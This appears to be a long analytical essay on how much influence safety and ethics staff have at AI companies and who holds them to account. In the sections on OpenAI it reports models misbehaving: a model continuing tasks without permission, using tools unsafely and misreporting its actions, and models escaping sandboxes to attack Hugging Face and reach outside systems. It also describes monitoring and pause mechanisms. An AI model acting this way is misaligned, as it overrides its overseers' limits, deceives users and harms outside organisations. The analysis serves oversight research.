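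The study found that companies' principles and structures were decoupled from what happened to products. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer note this finding in *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) and looked at the gap more closely. Between February and July 2023 they interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics, or had done so in the previous three years, at eight technology companies in the United States. Half came from social media companies and half from companies that sell technology to other businesses.

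These staff had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem rarely gets in a product team's way, while fixing it may delay a launch or remove a feature. One applied scientist, brought in three months before a major launch at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, summed up the instructions as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." In the same study, a participant whose team had added a fairness metric to their company's system for comparing versions of a product said that getting people to act on it was a separate matter.

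In a dispute over a generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team refused because it regarded the feature as a selling point. It kept the feature but eventually accepted the ethics team's more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system, so the ethics team changed some of the product's settings but did not get to decide what the product was for.

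Ahlawat and colleagues found that three kinds of argument could move a product team:

- **The law.** This worked best. According to one participant, a single lawyer who said that regulation required something could override any amount of disagreement from executives.
- **Product quality.** Staff argued that customers would not buy a language model that made things up or produced abusive text.
- **A crisis.** During elections, unrest or a public scandal, ethics staff could briefly change models with little resistance. One engineer's method for separating types of sensitive content in such a period led to a broader project.

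All three arguments advanced the work but also narrowed it. One participant's team had worked on transparency and explanation. After it moved to legal compliance, it found it harder to take a broad view of ethics. Teams that argued from product quality had trouble justifying projects that affected few users. A product manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to proceed if a project carried no legal risk in the near future and clearly hurt the product. Edelman's complaint handlers had narrowed discrimination claims in much the same way.

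Some staff changed the decision-making procedure. At one company, reviews of a product's possible harms were optional at first, and the ethics staff had to ask teams to take part. The reviews later became compulsory with the leadership's support. Product teams then expected the review and had to think about harms beforehand, although they usually still made the final decision about the product.

Not all of the interviewees wanted more power. Many said their main contribution was to supply accurate analysis, and that they lacked the background to settle trade-offs about the product. One was frustrated when product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought product managers should make the decision. This may be a considered view of the job, or people may have come to accept a limit they couldn't change, and an interviewer who hears only the conclusion can't easily tell which.

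### What changed by 2025

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 empirical studies published up to August 2025. In the early studies, individual enthusiasts mostly improvised the work. Studies published since 2023 more often describe specialised jobs, regular fairness tests, internal audits and oversight boards. Some employees' performance targets now include documenting model evaluations, a small version of what the ethics owners asked for in 2019. Emmanuelle Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought people in general had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

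But more than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies often give this work a lower priority than other AI development. Better procedures also don't necessarily give staff a larger part in choosing the question. Deng and colleagues found, for example, that companies increasingly involve users in testing, but usually after the core features are final. Users can then report faults but have little say over the design.

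A company can also have good tools that its employees see no reason to use. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes a study at one technology organisation, where researchers sat in on meetings and held five formal interviews. They had planned to improve templates, checklists and audits, but found that practitioners' resistance to engaging with them was a more pressing problem.

Staff who can choose the question may not choose the one the public would. Deng and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Maurice Jakesch and others, in which a representative sample of Americans gave higher priority to transparency, accountability and privacy than AI practitioners did.

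### Frontier developers

There is very little published interview research on safety staff at frontier developers. In the closest study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier companies and four had done so previously. The interviewers asked about AI systems that automate AI research, not about how safety teams influence decisions, and they did not select people for working on safety.

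All the current employees of frontier companies said that their companies regularly discussed AI systems improving themselves and encouraged these conversations. One was impressed that leaders raised the worries themselves. In contrast, responsible AI was a taboo topic at the companies of 2019. But employees can discuss a danger freely without being able to change what the company does about it. Several participants also pointed out that strong believers in rapid AI progress tend to join these companies, so staff and leaders may agree on the main assumptions before any discussion starts.

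Of the 20 participants with a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected companies to release them. If companies do keep these models internal, safety staff will no longer be able to argue that a model could disappoint customers, which is one of the best arguments product ethics teams have.

Other research has studied frontier developers only indirectly. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) analysed OpenAI's public documents and found that they are mostly about safety and risk and don't use the frameworks or vocabulary of academic ethics. Public documents can't show which arguments persuade people inside the company. An ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues (2024) covered the wider AI safety community, including its forums and prize competitions. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety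 and Alignment Research* (2026), the ethnography found that close networks and shared jargon give the community influence, and that its members risk coming to think alike. A safety team that recruits heavily from this community could agree quickly that something is dangerous but take longer to notice dangers the community has overlooked.

### How far the interviews can be trusted

Most of these studies are small. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed, with an average of 27 participants. Only three papers used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work, and only two used controlled experiments. Researchers often found participants through personal contacts, LinkedIn or referrals from earlier interviewees. Frustrated employees may be more eager to talk than satisfied ones, but the most frustrated may already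 have left the field, so it isn't clear which way this biases the results.

Confidentiality makes the accounts hard to check. Rakova and colleagues recorded only 11 of their 26 interviews, and Ahlawat and colleagues did not publish which participant worked for which company. These precautions let people speak more openly, but readers can't compare an ethics worker's account with a product manager's account of the same events.

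Interviews may also miss some of the staff's influence. Metcalf and colleagues observed that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch. Many of Ahlawat's participants admitted that they knew little about how product teams reached their final decisions. An analyst whose report helped stop a feature might never find out, and would tell an interviewer that the report had no effect.

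The people in these samples also had different jobs from many safety staff at AI developers. Rakova and colleagues left out people who did only research. Ahlawat and colleagues left out researchers with no connection to products, and did not seek out legal and policy teams. Their studies therefore provide little evidence about alignment researchers and governance staff.

The difference in subject matter between product ethics and catastrophic risk is harder to allow for. A company can measure unfair treatment among its existing users, and the people affected can complain, but nobody can measure a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Ahlawat's participants found it difficult to interest product leaders in harms that seemed hypothetical, so catastrophic risk should be a harder case to make. But a frontier developer that has published thresholds for dangerous capabilities has already accepted that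 some hypothetical harms matter, which many of the product ethics teams were still trying to establish.

### Whether building the technology gives safety researchers more influence

One of Ahlawat's participants had worked on a team with its own managers, engineers and designers but no product, so the team had to find products to work on. Many safety researchers at AI developers don't have this problem, because they build methods that go into the model. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 2,182 papers on AI safety from 2020 to 2025 and found that 35 percent were about interpretability, 19 percent about red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and 18 percent about alignment training. Only about 1 percent studied people. The count covers published papers, including those from universities, so it is only a rough guide to what company staff do.

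A model that ignores instructions or helps criminals is both dangerous and a bad product, so a company has commercial reasons to want much of the work safety researchers do. They should therefore be involved earlier than an ethics team that arrives three months before launch. They also know the model well enough to notice when a test measures the wrong thing, and replacing them could be slow and expensive. The risk managers at Saxon gained influence in a similar way, by making tools that other managers wanted.

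However, a company can keep using a technique without consulting its inventor, as with a bank's risk tools. The technique can also make management less likely to ask the larger question. Suppose a researcher warns that a model is too dangerous to release, then finds a way to make it refuse most harmful requests. Management now has a better answer to "How can we release this safely?" and less reason to ask whether it should be building the model. The researcher has reduced a real danger, and may reasonably prefer that to losing an argument about whether to go ahead. But people who are good at building solutions also have a professional reason to describe problems as ones they can solve, a habit Metcalf and colleagues found among the ethics owners.

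## What have safety staff at frontier developers been able to change?

Most of what outsiders know about decisions inside leading AI developers comes from company announcements or leaks, and both distort the picture. Companies usually write "we" in announcements, so readers can't tell whether a tester or the chief executive first proposed a change. Leaks tend to come from people who lost an argument. If a safety researcher persuades a colleague over lunch to drop a risky training method, neither has a reason to tell a journalist. The public record therefore probably exaggerates how often safety staff quarrel with management and misses many small cases where they got their way. It is more reliable on large decisions, which are hard to hide.

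Hall's three orders of change (settings, tools and goals) are still useful for sorting these cases, provided we also ask who raised the question, who decided, and what had just happened outside the team.

### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company had expected to build the model into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, and that the decision came just before its annual developer conference.

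OpenAI paused the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over problems its safety team had found. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, and gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that major developers have rarely shelved a model on safety grounds.

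Jain explained the decision in public, though under OpenAI's 2025 framework the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on a launch. The safety team had stopped a lucrative release by answering its assigned question. At most, the company changed how much unauthorised or misreported activity it would tolerate in a product. Even that is uncertain, because the model may have failed to meet an existing standard.

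The bar still involved a judgement. Jain said there was a trade-off, because GPT-6.1 Astra was also less "lazy" than earlier models, meaning less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. As Mint describes it, OpenAI had to choose between a more persistent model and one that stayed within its authority. Test scores can't determine how much disobedience to accept in exchange for persistence, so the people who interpreted the results also had some influence over the criteria.

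Circumstances also helped them. In July, OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Another of its models had got into an Australian health database, and only days earlier the company had suspended much of its work on its most capable systems. Launching a model that its own tests showed to be more deceptive than the last would have been hard to defend. An agent that misreports its work is also a bad product, and product quality was one of the few arguments that worked for the ethics staff Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed. The safety team's influence would be much clearer if the company stopped a launch when there had been no recent incidents, over a danger that customers would never notice.

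Earlier in September, OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra even though it rated the model "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. One explanation for the different treatment is that a company can restrict who uses a dangerous capability, while a tendency to exceed instructions affects every customer who uses the model.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributes the company's strict biological safeguards partly to worrying results in trials of how much its models help people with biological tasks. He does so in a reply to a critic, which the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei also lists the safeguards among the decisions that cost the company commercially. However, he was defending Anthropic's record, so he had good reason to pick cases in which it had listened to its testers.

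### How capability thresholds spread

Safety staff have been able to do more with tools, although the best-known one, the "responsible scaling policy", began partly outside the companies. ARC Evals, a small nonprofit that tested models for dangerous abilities, developed the idea in 2023. A developer would state in advance which abilities it would test for, and which protections it would need before continuing if a model had them. Anthropic published the first such policy that September and credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that inspired it. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework.

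Several people at ARC Evals and its parent organisation had worked at OpenAI. They knew how the companies built models but no longer needed a manager's permission to propose a rule, making them a good example of what Heclo called policy middlemen. Timing also helped. ChatGPT had made AI a political subject within months of its release in late 2022, and before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023 the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. The companies needed something to publish, and a worked-out proposal was available. British Treasury officials had been in a similar position with cash limits.

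*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR (formerly ARC Evals), compares the three companies' policies and finds that they set conditions for halting development as well as deployment if a developer's protections are inadequate. The policies also call for evaluations designed to bring out a model's full capabilities, typically during training and before and after deployment.

The frameworks gave testers a formal place in the decision. OpenAI's original framework assigned the company's Preparedness team to examine the limits of its models, run evaluations and combine the results into reports. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, liked the separate thresholds for deployment and further training. He also warned that no group of testers can find everything that internet users will find after a release, so a company should set its thresholds with a margin for abilities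 the testers missed.

On Hall's scale this was a second-order change, because the companies still aimed to build more capable models. But unlike most new tools, the halting clauses specified circumstances in which the company would have to put its main goal aside, which gave staff a written commitment to point to.

Legislators have since started to set part of the agenda. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to match the Californian and European rules, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation and said that it included internal practices that go beyond the law. A version written for regulators can also be narrower than the voluntary one. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, complained that Anthropic's compliance framework was weaker than its own scaling policy and had no binding provisions on using models inside the company. In an exchange reproduced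 by Mowshowitz, Amodei replied that Anthropic needed the flexibility.

### From a failed sandbox to safety cases

Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had relied heavily on sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep a model under test away from the outside world. In that incident, its models escaped their sandboxes. OpenAI later wrote that this showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

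The first replacement came in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text). The classifiers pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, stolen data or attempts to get round safeguards. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covers, and the wider security programme delayed research considerably.

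On 20 September the new system had to handle a real incident. A research model in training that should not have had internet access reached a public chatbot through a weakness in DNS, the system that translates web addresses. Mint reports that the monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The human response took much longer than the August rule allowed, if the rule covered that run.

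Eight days later OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases, the same day it announced that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. A training run would now pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time. The guidelines also set out a procedure for approving a run, which 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes in detail for a Chinese financial news site:

1. Staff write a safety case covering the model's alignment training, its containment and the monitoring of its behaviour.
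2. Another team member writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI starts a plan to pause all the affected runs.

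The dissent report counters uncertainty absorption because someone is assigned to find doubts and record them in a separate document. It would have been useful to the Thiokol engineers, whose objections never reached the people responsible for launching Challenger.

The head of safety's veto over training is an even larger change, because under OpenAI's 2025 framework safety staff could advise against a launch but not block it. It also applies earlier, before the company has spent money on a finished model and promised it to customers. But its strength depends on the position of the person who holds it. OpenAI's head of safety reports to a research executive, and Thiokol's managers gave up their power to stop a launch after half an hour's discussion. The guidelines are also still changing as OpenAI introduces them.

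According to 卜, the senior leader of each run is directly responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in performance reviews. The ethics owners whom Metcalf and colleagues met in 2019 wanted something similar but had almost no way to get it.

OpenAI's announcement credits no particular employee with these ideas, but some of the evidence behind them came from safety staff. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) describes three researchers, whom OpenAI dismissed in October for reasons they dispute, as instrumental in investigating the Hugging Face attack. Senior management decided to adopt the ideas after two failures that outsiders knew about. The change resembled how British officials replaced one tool of economic policy with another, except that OpenAI took about ten weeks.

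By November, OpenAI had extended the approach. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves to customers. It also trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment. A researcher would have found it difficult to win such requirements in June, when the sandbox still seemed to work.

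### Slowing down without changing course

In August 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to deploy, and put its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity as the immediate causes. It adds that signals from upcoming models showed the company needed a broader approach than its existing framework.

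Sam Altman was blunter about those signals, telling the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Mowshowitz thinks this misalignment was perhaps the main reason for the slowdown. If he is right, safety researchers influenced the decision more than the official explanation suggests, because somebody had to measure the misalignment before Altman could act on it. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that Altman also presented the pause as keeping a promise to intervene when capabilities outran safety work, so the promise gave him a way to justify an expensive decision.

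OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). After the 20 September incident, it suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

Both pauses temporarily put safety ahead of speed, which makes them the closest thing in OpenAI's record to a third-order change. But OpenAI kept its goal of building more capable models. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November, calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The pauses gave staff time to repair the tools so that the company could resume. Repairs like these don't tell us whether the goal will last, since British governments also spent years trying to rescue Keynesian policy with extra controls before they abandoned it.

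The same proposal does include a limit on how far AI should surpass people, though it is hard to trace where that idea came from. The Turkish news outlet Anews reports that the proposal builds on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on improvements in monitoring before they crossed each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman likewise proposed that the first threshold should depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model.

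Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, said he had been warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. OpenAI replied that monitoring had long been a core part of its research (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). Korbak's warnings may have influenced Pachocki, or both men may have drawn on the same body of work. Carol Weiss described this sort of gradual influence, and here even the participants might disagree about whose idea it was.

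A monitoring threshold would also give technical staff considerable discretion. The proposal would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's published figures come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Whoever chooses the test text and corrects for the missing gains would largely decide when a company has reached a threshold.

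Anthropic slowed down too. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, after its models had breached real organisations during tests. It also delayed pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, by six weeks for its new frontier models. According to InfoCom, Anthropic said it took that decision independently of any security incidents. If so, this is a rare case of a developer slowing down without being forced to by a visible failure, though a company has an obvious interest in presenting a delay as unrelated to its accidents.

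### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Six months before these delays, Anthropic had dropped the rule that might have required them. Its scaling policy had committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment and relies more on published plans for safety work and regular reports on risk. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

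Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. More broadly, he argues that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible, and that it can do this far more effectively at the frontier. On this view, a careful developer that stops alone loses its influence and leaves the field to less careful rivals.

Calvin objected that Anthropic had abandoned its promise to slow or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about the risks. The two men disagree partly about how rivals would respond to a pause, and they may also differ on how hard the safety problem is. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks good if the remaining problems mainly require competent, conscientious work, and that the outlook is grim for everyone if they require much more than that. Staying at the frontier with good staff might be enough in the first case, but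 in the second, being able to stop matters more than almost anything else the company could do.

The change also affects what safety staff have to prove. Under the old pledge, an employee who thought the company should pause needed to show that its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, that employee may also have to show that Anthropic is far enough ahead of its competitors to pause. The company's commercial and research leaders have more information and authority on that question, so a tester could be right about every technical point and still fail to secure a pause.

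This is the clearest change in how either company ranks its goals, and it was towards less restraint. It followed competition rather than an accident. Safety staff may well have supported it, since someone who thinks rivals would behave worse has a sincere reason to keep Anthropic competing.

Anthropic's later delays show that a company can slow down without a binding promise. But management can end a discretionary pause for any reason, without having to admit to breaking a rule. A company that wants out of a written pledge at least has to change it in public, as Anthropic did.

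### Choosing what to study

Managers can also influence safety work by deciding what staff may study or publish. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on AGI Readiness, left in October 2024. His group had advised on how well the company and the world were preparing for artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most kinds of work. He wrote that OpenAI's publication constraints had become too much for him and that he could do some research more effectively elsewhere. He thought it reasonable for a company to have some constraints, and had helped write OpenAI's. OpenAI replied that it supported his decision to pursue policy research outside the industry.

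Five months later, Brundage criticised OpenAI's account of GPT-2 (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). OpenAI had released the model in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse. A new company post treated this caution as something OpenAI had since moved beyond, but Brundage thought it had been sensible given what people knew at the time. He worried that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

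OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 come much closer to his position, since they require evidence of safety before training continues. But by then he had been gone for nearly two years and OpenAI's models had attacked another company, so the change is weak evidence that internal persuasion succeeded.

Wired reported in December 2025 that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left, and that people close to the team thought the company had become reluctant to publish work on the harm AI might do to the economy. One of those who left, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. In an internal message, the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered that OpenAI should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, because it was putting the technology into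 the world. A spokesperson defended the team's work as rigorous and said the company had expanded its economic research.

Kwon's argument is reasonable for the head of a department that has to act on what it learns, but it could also discourage research into problems that OpenAI can't solve, or could solve only by doing less of something profitable. Metcalf and colleagues saw the same tendency among ethics owners. A study that nobody starts leaves even less evidence than a test result that managers ignore, so outsiders could learn something by comparing what the economists publish before and after they leave, though those who leave may have had unusual interests to begin with.

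### Six changes to the organisation chart

Disputes about safety teams often centre on where they sit in the company. OpenAI has reorganised its own repeatedly.

OpenAI created the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out, within four years, how to control AI much more intelligent than people, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. The National's *Former OpenAI executive says safety has taken a backseat* (2024) reports that one of them, Jan Leike, said disagreements with the leadership had reached a breaking point and called for cultural change. He also said the team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its research, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had a lot more to do.

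AGI Readiness ended when Brundage left that October, and its members moved to other teams. The Mission Alignment team lasted from September 2024 until February 2026. Its members, about half a dozen people, promoted the company's mission among staff and the public. OpenAI called the team's closure a routine reorganisation and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist.

A larger change followed in July 2026. Stan (2026) writes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems for two years, was leaving. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

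Press accounts differ on what happened to Heidecke's job. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) describes the new executive as replacing the head of safety, while Stan says Jain took over temporarily during a search for a permanent successor. By August OpenAI was calling Jain its head of safety. So the company still had a senior person whose whole job was safety, one level below an executive who was also responsible for delivering research.

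In August the Financial Times and OpenAI disagreed over whether the company had disbanded its Preparedness team. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) shows that they agree on much of the substance. Separate senior staff lead the work on biological and cyber risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree on whether this is still a team. Constantin wrote that no single team now had the whole picture, and OpenAI answered that all of these leaders report to Jain.

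The dispute matters because somebody has to notice dangers that cross the boundaries between specialists, as when a model good at hacking can also get into a laboratory's equipment. A head of safety can do this if she has the time and staff, but if the leads mostly send her separate summaries, OpenAI will have created the structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA.

According to DIGITIMES, Google planned to transfer its responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation in early September 2026, closer to the people who handle lobbying and public policy. Some employees worried that the team would lose independence and become worse at identifying risks in new models.

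### Lost independence or better access

Critics of OpenAI's July merger can argue that a research executive wants training to go well and on time. A safety report that might delay a model now goes through someone who would share the consequences of the delay, and who can soften the report without suppressing anything in it.

Supporters of integrated teams can answer that separate safety teams often learn about a model too late to change it. Safety staff who share a manager with the people training the model can see early results, alter the training data and get computing time without negotiating across departments. The Superalignment team had its own leaders and a public promise of resources, but by Leike's account it still didn't get enough resources. The risk managers at the British bank Saxon gained influence by working closely with the rest of the business.

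OpenAI's actions in the following months fit the supporters' account better than the critics would have predicted. The company paused training twice, shelved a model that failed its safety tests and gave the head of safety a veto over training runs. But the Hugging Face attack happened within days of the merger, and it would have strengthened the safety staff under almost any organisational structure. To judge the effect of the merger itself, we would need to see how the company behaves after a year without a public incident.

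Google's move is harder to defend as a way to give responsibility staff access, because it takes them further from the people who build the models. The staff may gain influence over products across Google and over what the company tells governments. But they will also answer to a department that has to protect the company's reputation, and so has a reason to prefer reassuring descriptions of risk.

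People inside and outside these companies have complained both when safety staff moved closer to research and when they moved away from it. Distance from researchers can't be the whole explanation, then. The studies of banks point to rank and access to the board, and a few other observations would help to separate the two readings:

| What to look at | If the team has lost independence | If the team has gained access |
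|---|---|---|
| First contact with a new model | Shortly before launch | Early in training, while changes are still cheap |
| Route to the final decision maker | A summary by the executive in charge of research or policy | The team's own report, including its doubts |
| Unwelcome test results | Managers change the test or the pass mark afterwards | Managers delay the launch or add conditions, even in quiet periods |
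| Computing time and staff | The first to go when a product needs them | Steady before a major launch |
| Choice of research topics | Work without a product use disappears | Staff keep some time for questions that managers did not ask |

Outsiders can see very little of what safety staff have been able to change. A published system card may show that a company changed a test, but it won't show how much computing time a team requested and didn't get. Departures are visible but are poor evidence either way, because people leave both merged and separate teams for many reasons. OpenAI's dissent reports could be more informative. If several reports before an incident raised the same objection, and the training teams promised each time to look into it later, that would be strong evidence that the new access was of little use.

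## On whose behalf does a private safety team speak, and who can call it to account?

Outsiders could learn a good deal from OpenAI's dissent reports, but only if someone outside the company can read them, ask about them and act on the answers, and OpenAI decides whether anyone can. Much the same is true of the rest of a safety team's work, so it matters whom the team serves when its view of the public interest differs from its employer's.

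### What accountability requires

People use "accountability" for anything from openness to courteous service. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), proposed a narrower definition for studying the institutions of the European Union. He treats it as a relationship between an actor, such as an official or an agency, and a forum, such as a superior, a court or a parliament. It has four steps:

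1. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum.
2. The forum can ask questions, including whether the conduct was legitimate.
3. The forum can pass judgement.
4. The actor may face consequences.

The consequences may be informal, such as bad publicity, and someone other than the forum may impose them. For example, an ombudsman usually can't punish an agency but can expose it to a parliament that can. Bovens insists that some consequence must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only handing over information.

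By this test, publishing a system card does not make a developer accountable, because no reader can demand an explanation of what the card leaves out. Consulting the public before a decision doesn't either, since nobody has yet had to answer for anything.

Bovens distinguishes political accountability forums (such as parliaments) from legal (courts), administrative (auditors), professional (fellow professionals) and social ones (interest groups). They apply different criteria, so an auditor may accept conduct that fellow professionals would condemn.

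### A civil servant and a head of safety

A useful comparison for a developer's head of safety is the permanent secretary, the top official in a British ministry. The permanent secretary is usually also the ministry's accounting officer, and so answers to Parliament in person for its spending.

| Step | Permanent secretary | Head of safety at a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining | To the minister, and to Parliament on spending | To an executive, and to the board if the company arranges it |
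| Questions | From the minister, and from the Public Accounts Committee in public hearings | From managers and directors, and from outsiders if the company agrees or an official inquiry compels it |
| Judgement | The committee publishes its findings, drawing on work by the National Audit Office | Managers assess the work privately |
| Consequences | Public criticism or loss of the post | Loss of the post or of pay, as management decides |

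The head of safety is therefore accountable to the employer at every step. No regular forum acts for the people who would suffer if the safety work were bad.

Bovens describes parliamentary democracy as a chain in which voters delegate authority to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to officials. Those who receive authority answer to those who delegated it. A head of safety answers to the chief executive, who answers to the directors, who answer to whoever elects them. Members of the public are at the end of this chain only if they own shares with enough votes, and at Anthropic they can't own such shares.

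### No protection and no standing

The lack of a public mandate weakens safety staff when they raise an unwelcome question. By contrast, a permanent secretary who thinks a project is poor value for money can ask the minister for a written direction to proceed. If the minister gives one, the project goes ahead, but the direction goes to the government's auditor and the ministry normally publishes it. The official can therefore put an objection on record without resigning, and the public can usually see who overruled it.

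No comparable rule covers a head of safety. An executive can overrule a safety head's objection, leave it in an internal file and later replace the person who made it. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says all three broke its rules on sensitive information. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Unless the dispute reaches a court or a regulator, no independent body has to decide which account is right, and employees still at OpenAI have to guess what they can safely say.

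The other effect would remain even if nobody could dismiss safety staff. Even as technical experts, they have no standing to decide for the public how much risk it should bear.

Rob Reich (2025), in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, describes this difference from the government's side. Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, worked at the US AI Safety Institute, which tested companies' models for dangers to national security. When someone thanked the staff for turning down better-paid jobs in industry, he objected that they were working in the "authoritative and legitimate institutions of democratic government", which he thought was a reason to prefer the job. A tester at a developer might run the same experiment but could not claim to be acting on the country's behalf.

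Safety staff can't easily claim to speak for other safety researchers either. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". On the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters against the use of AI to build more powerful AI. The speakers included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company in September. Anthropic replied that it remains committed to putting safety and people at the centre of its work.

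### Whether more power would be enough

Many proposals would give safety staff more power, typically a veto that management can't override. This would help with the lack of protection, as it would have helped Thiokol's engineers.

Giving a safety team the final say on launches would not give its staff standing to speak for the public, and could make the lack of it matter more. Suppose a head of safety with that power thinks a new model has a one in 1,000 chance of contributing to an epidemic. If she approves the launch, she accepts that risk for millions of people who don't know who she is and can't question her, and nobody who represents them can remove her.

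If she refuses, most of those people stay roughly where they were, so it seems reasonable to require less of a mandate to stop a dangerous project than to start one. This is the best argument for giving private staff a veto. The argument is imperfect, because people who would have benefited from the model lose something, and a less careful rival may release a similar one.

When a head of safety doesn't use a veto, executives can cite that decision as approval of the launch. Reich worried about a similar effect at the AI Safety Institute. Companies were interested in voluntary government tests partly because they could then say that someone outside the company had tested their models. The institute therefore had to keep explaining that its few narrow tests did not certify a model as safe. An unused private veto could offer the same reassurance with even less basis.

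Giving safety staff more power comes closest to being enough when somebody with a mandate has already set the criteria. If a legislature decides how much help with biological weapons a model may give, for example, the staff mainly need good tests and the power to enforce the limit. Without such a decision, giving them more power replaces the chief executive's judgement with theirs, which may well be an improvement but gives the public no more say than before.

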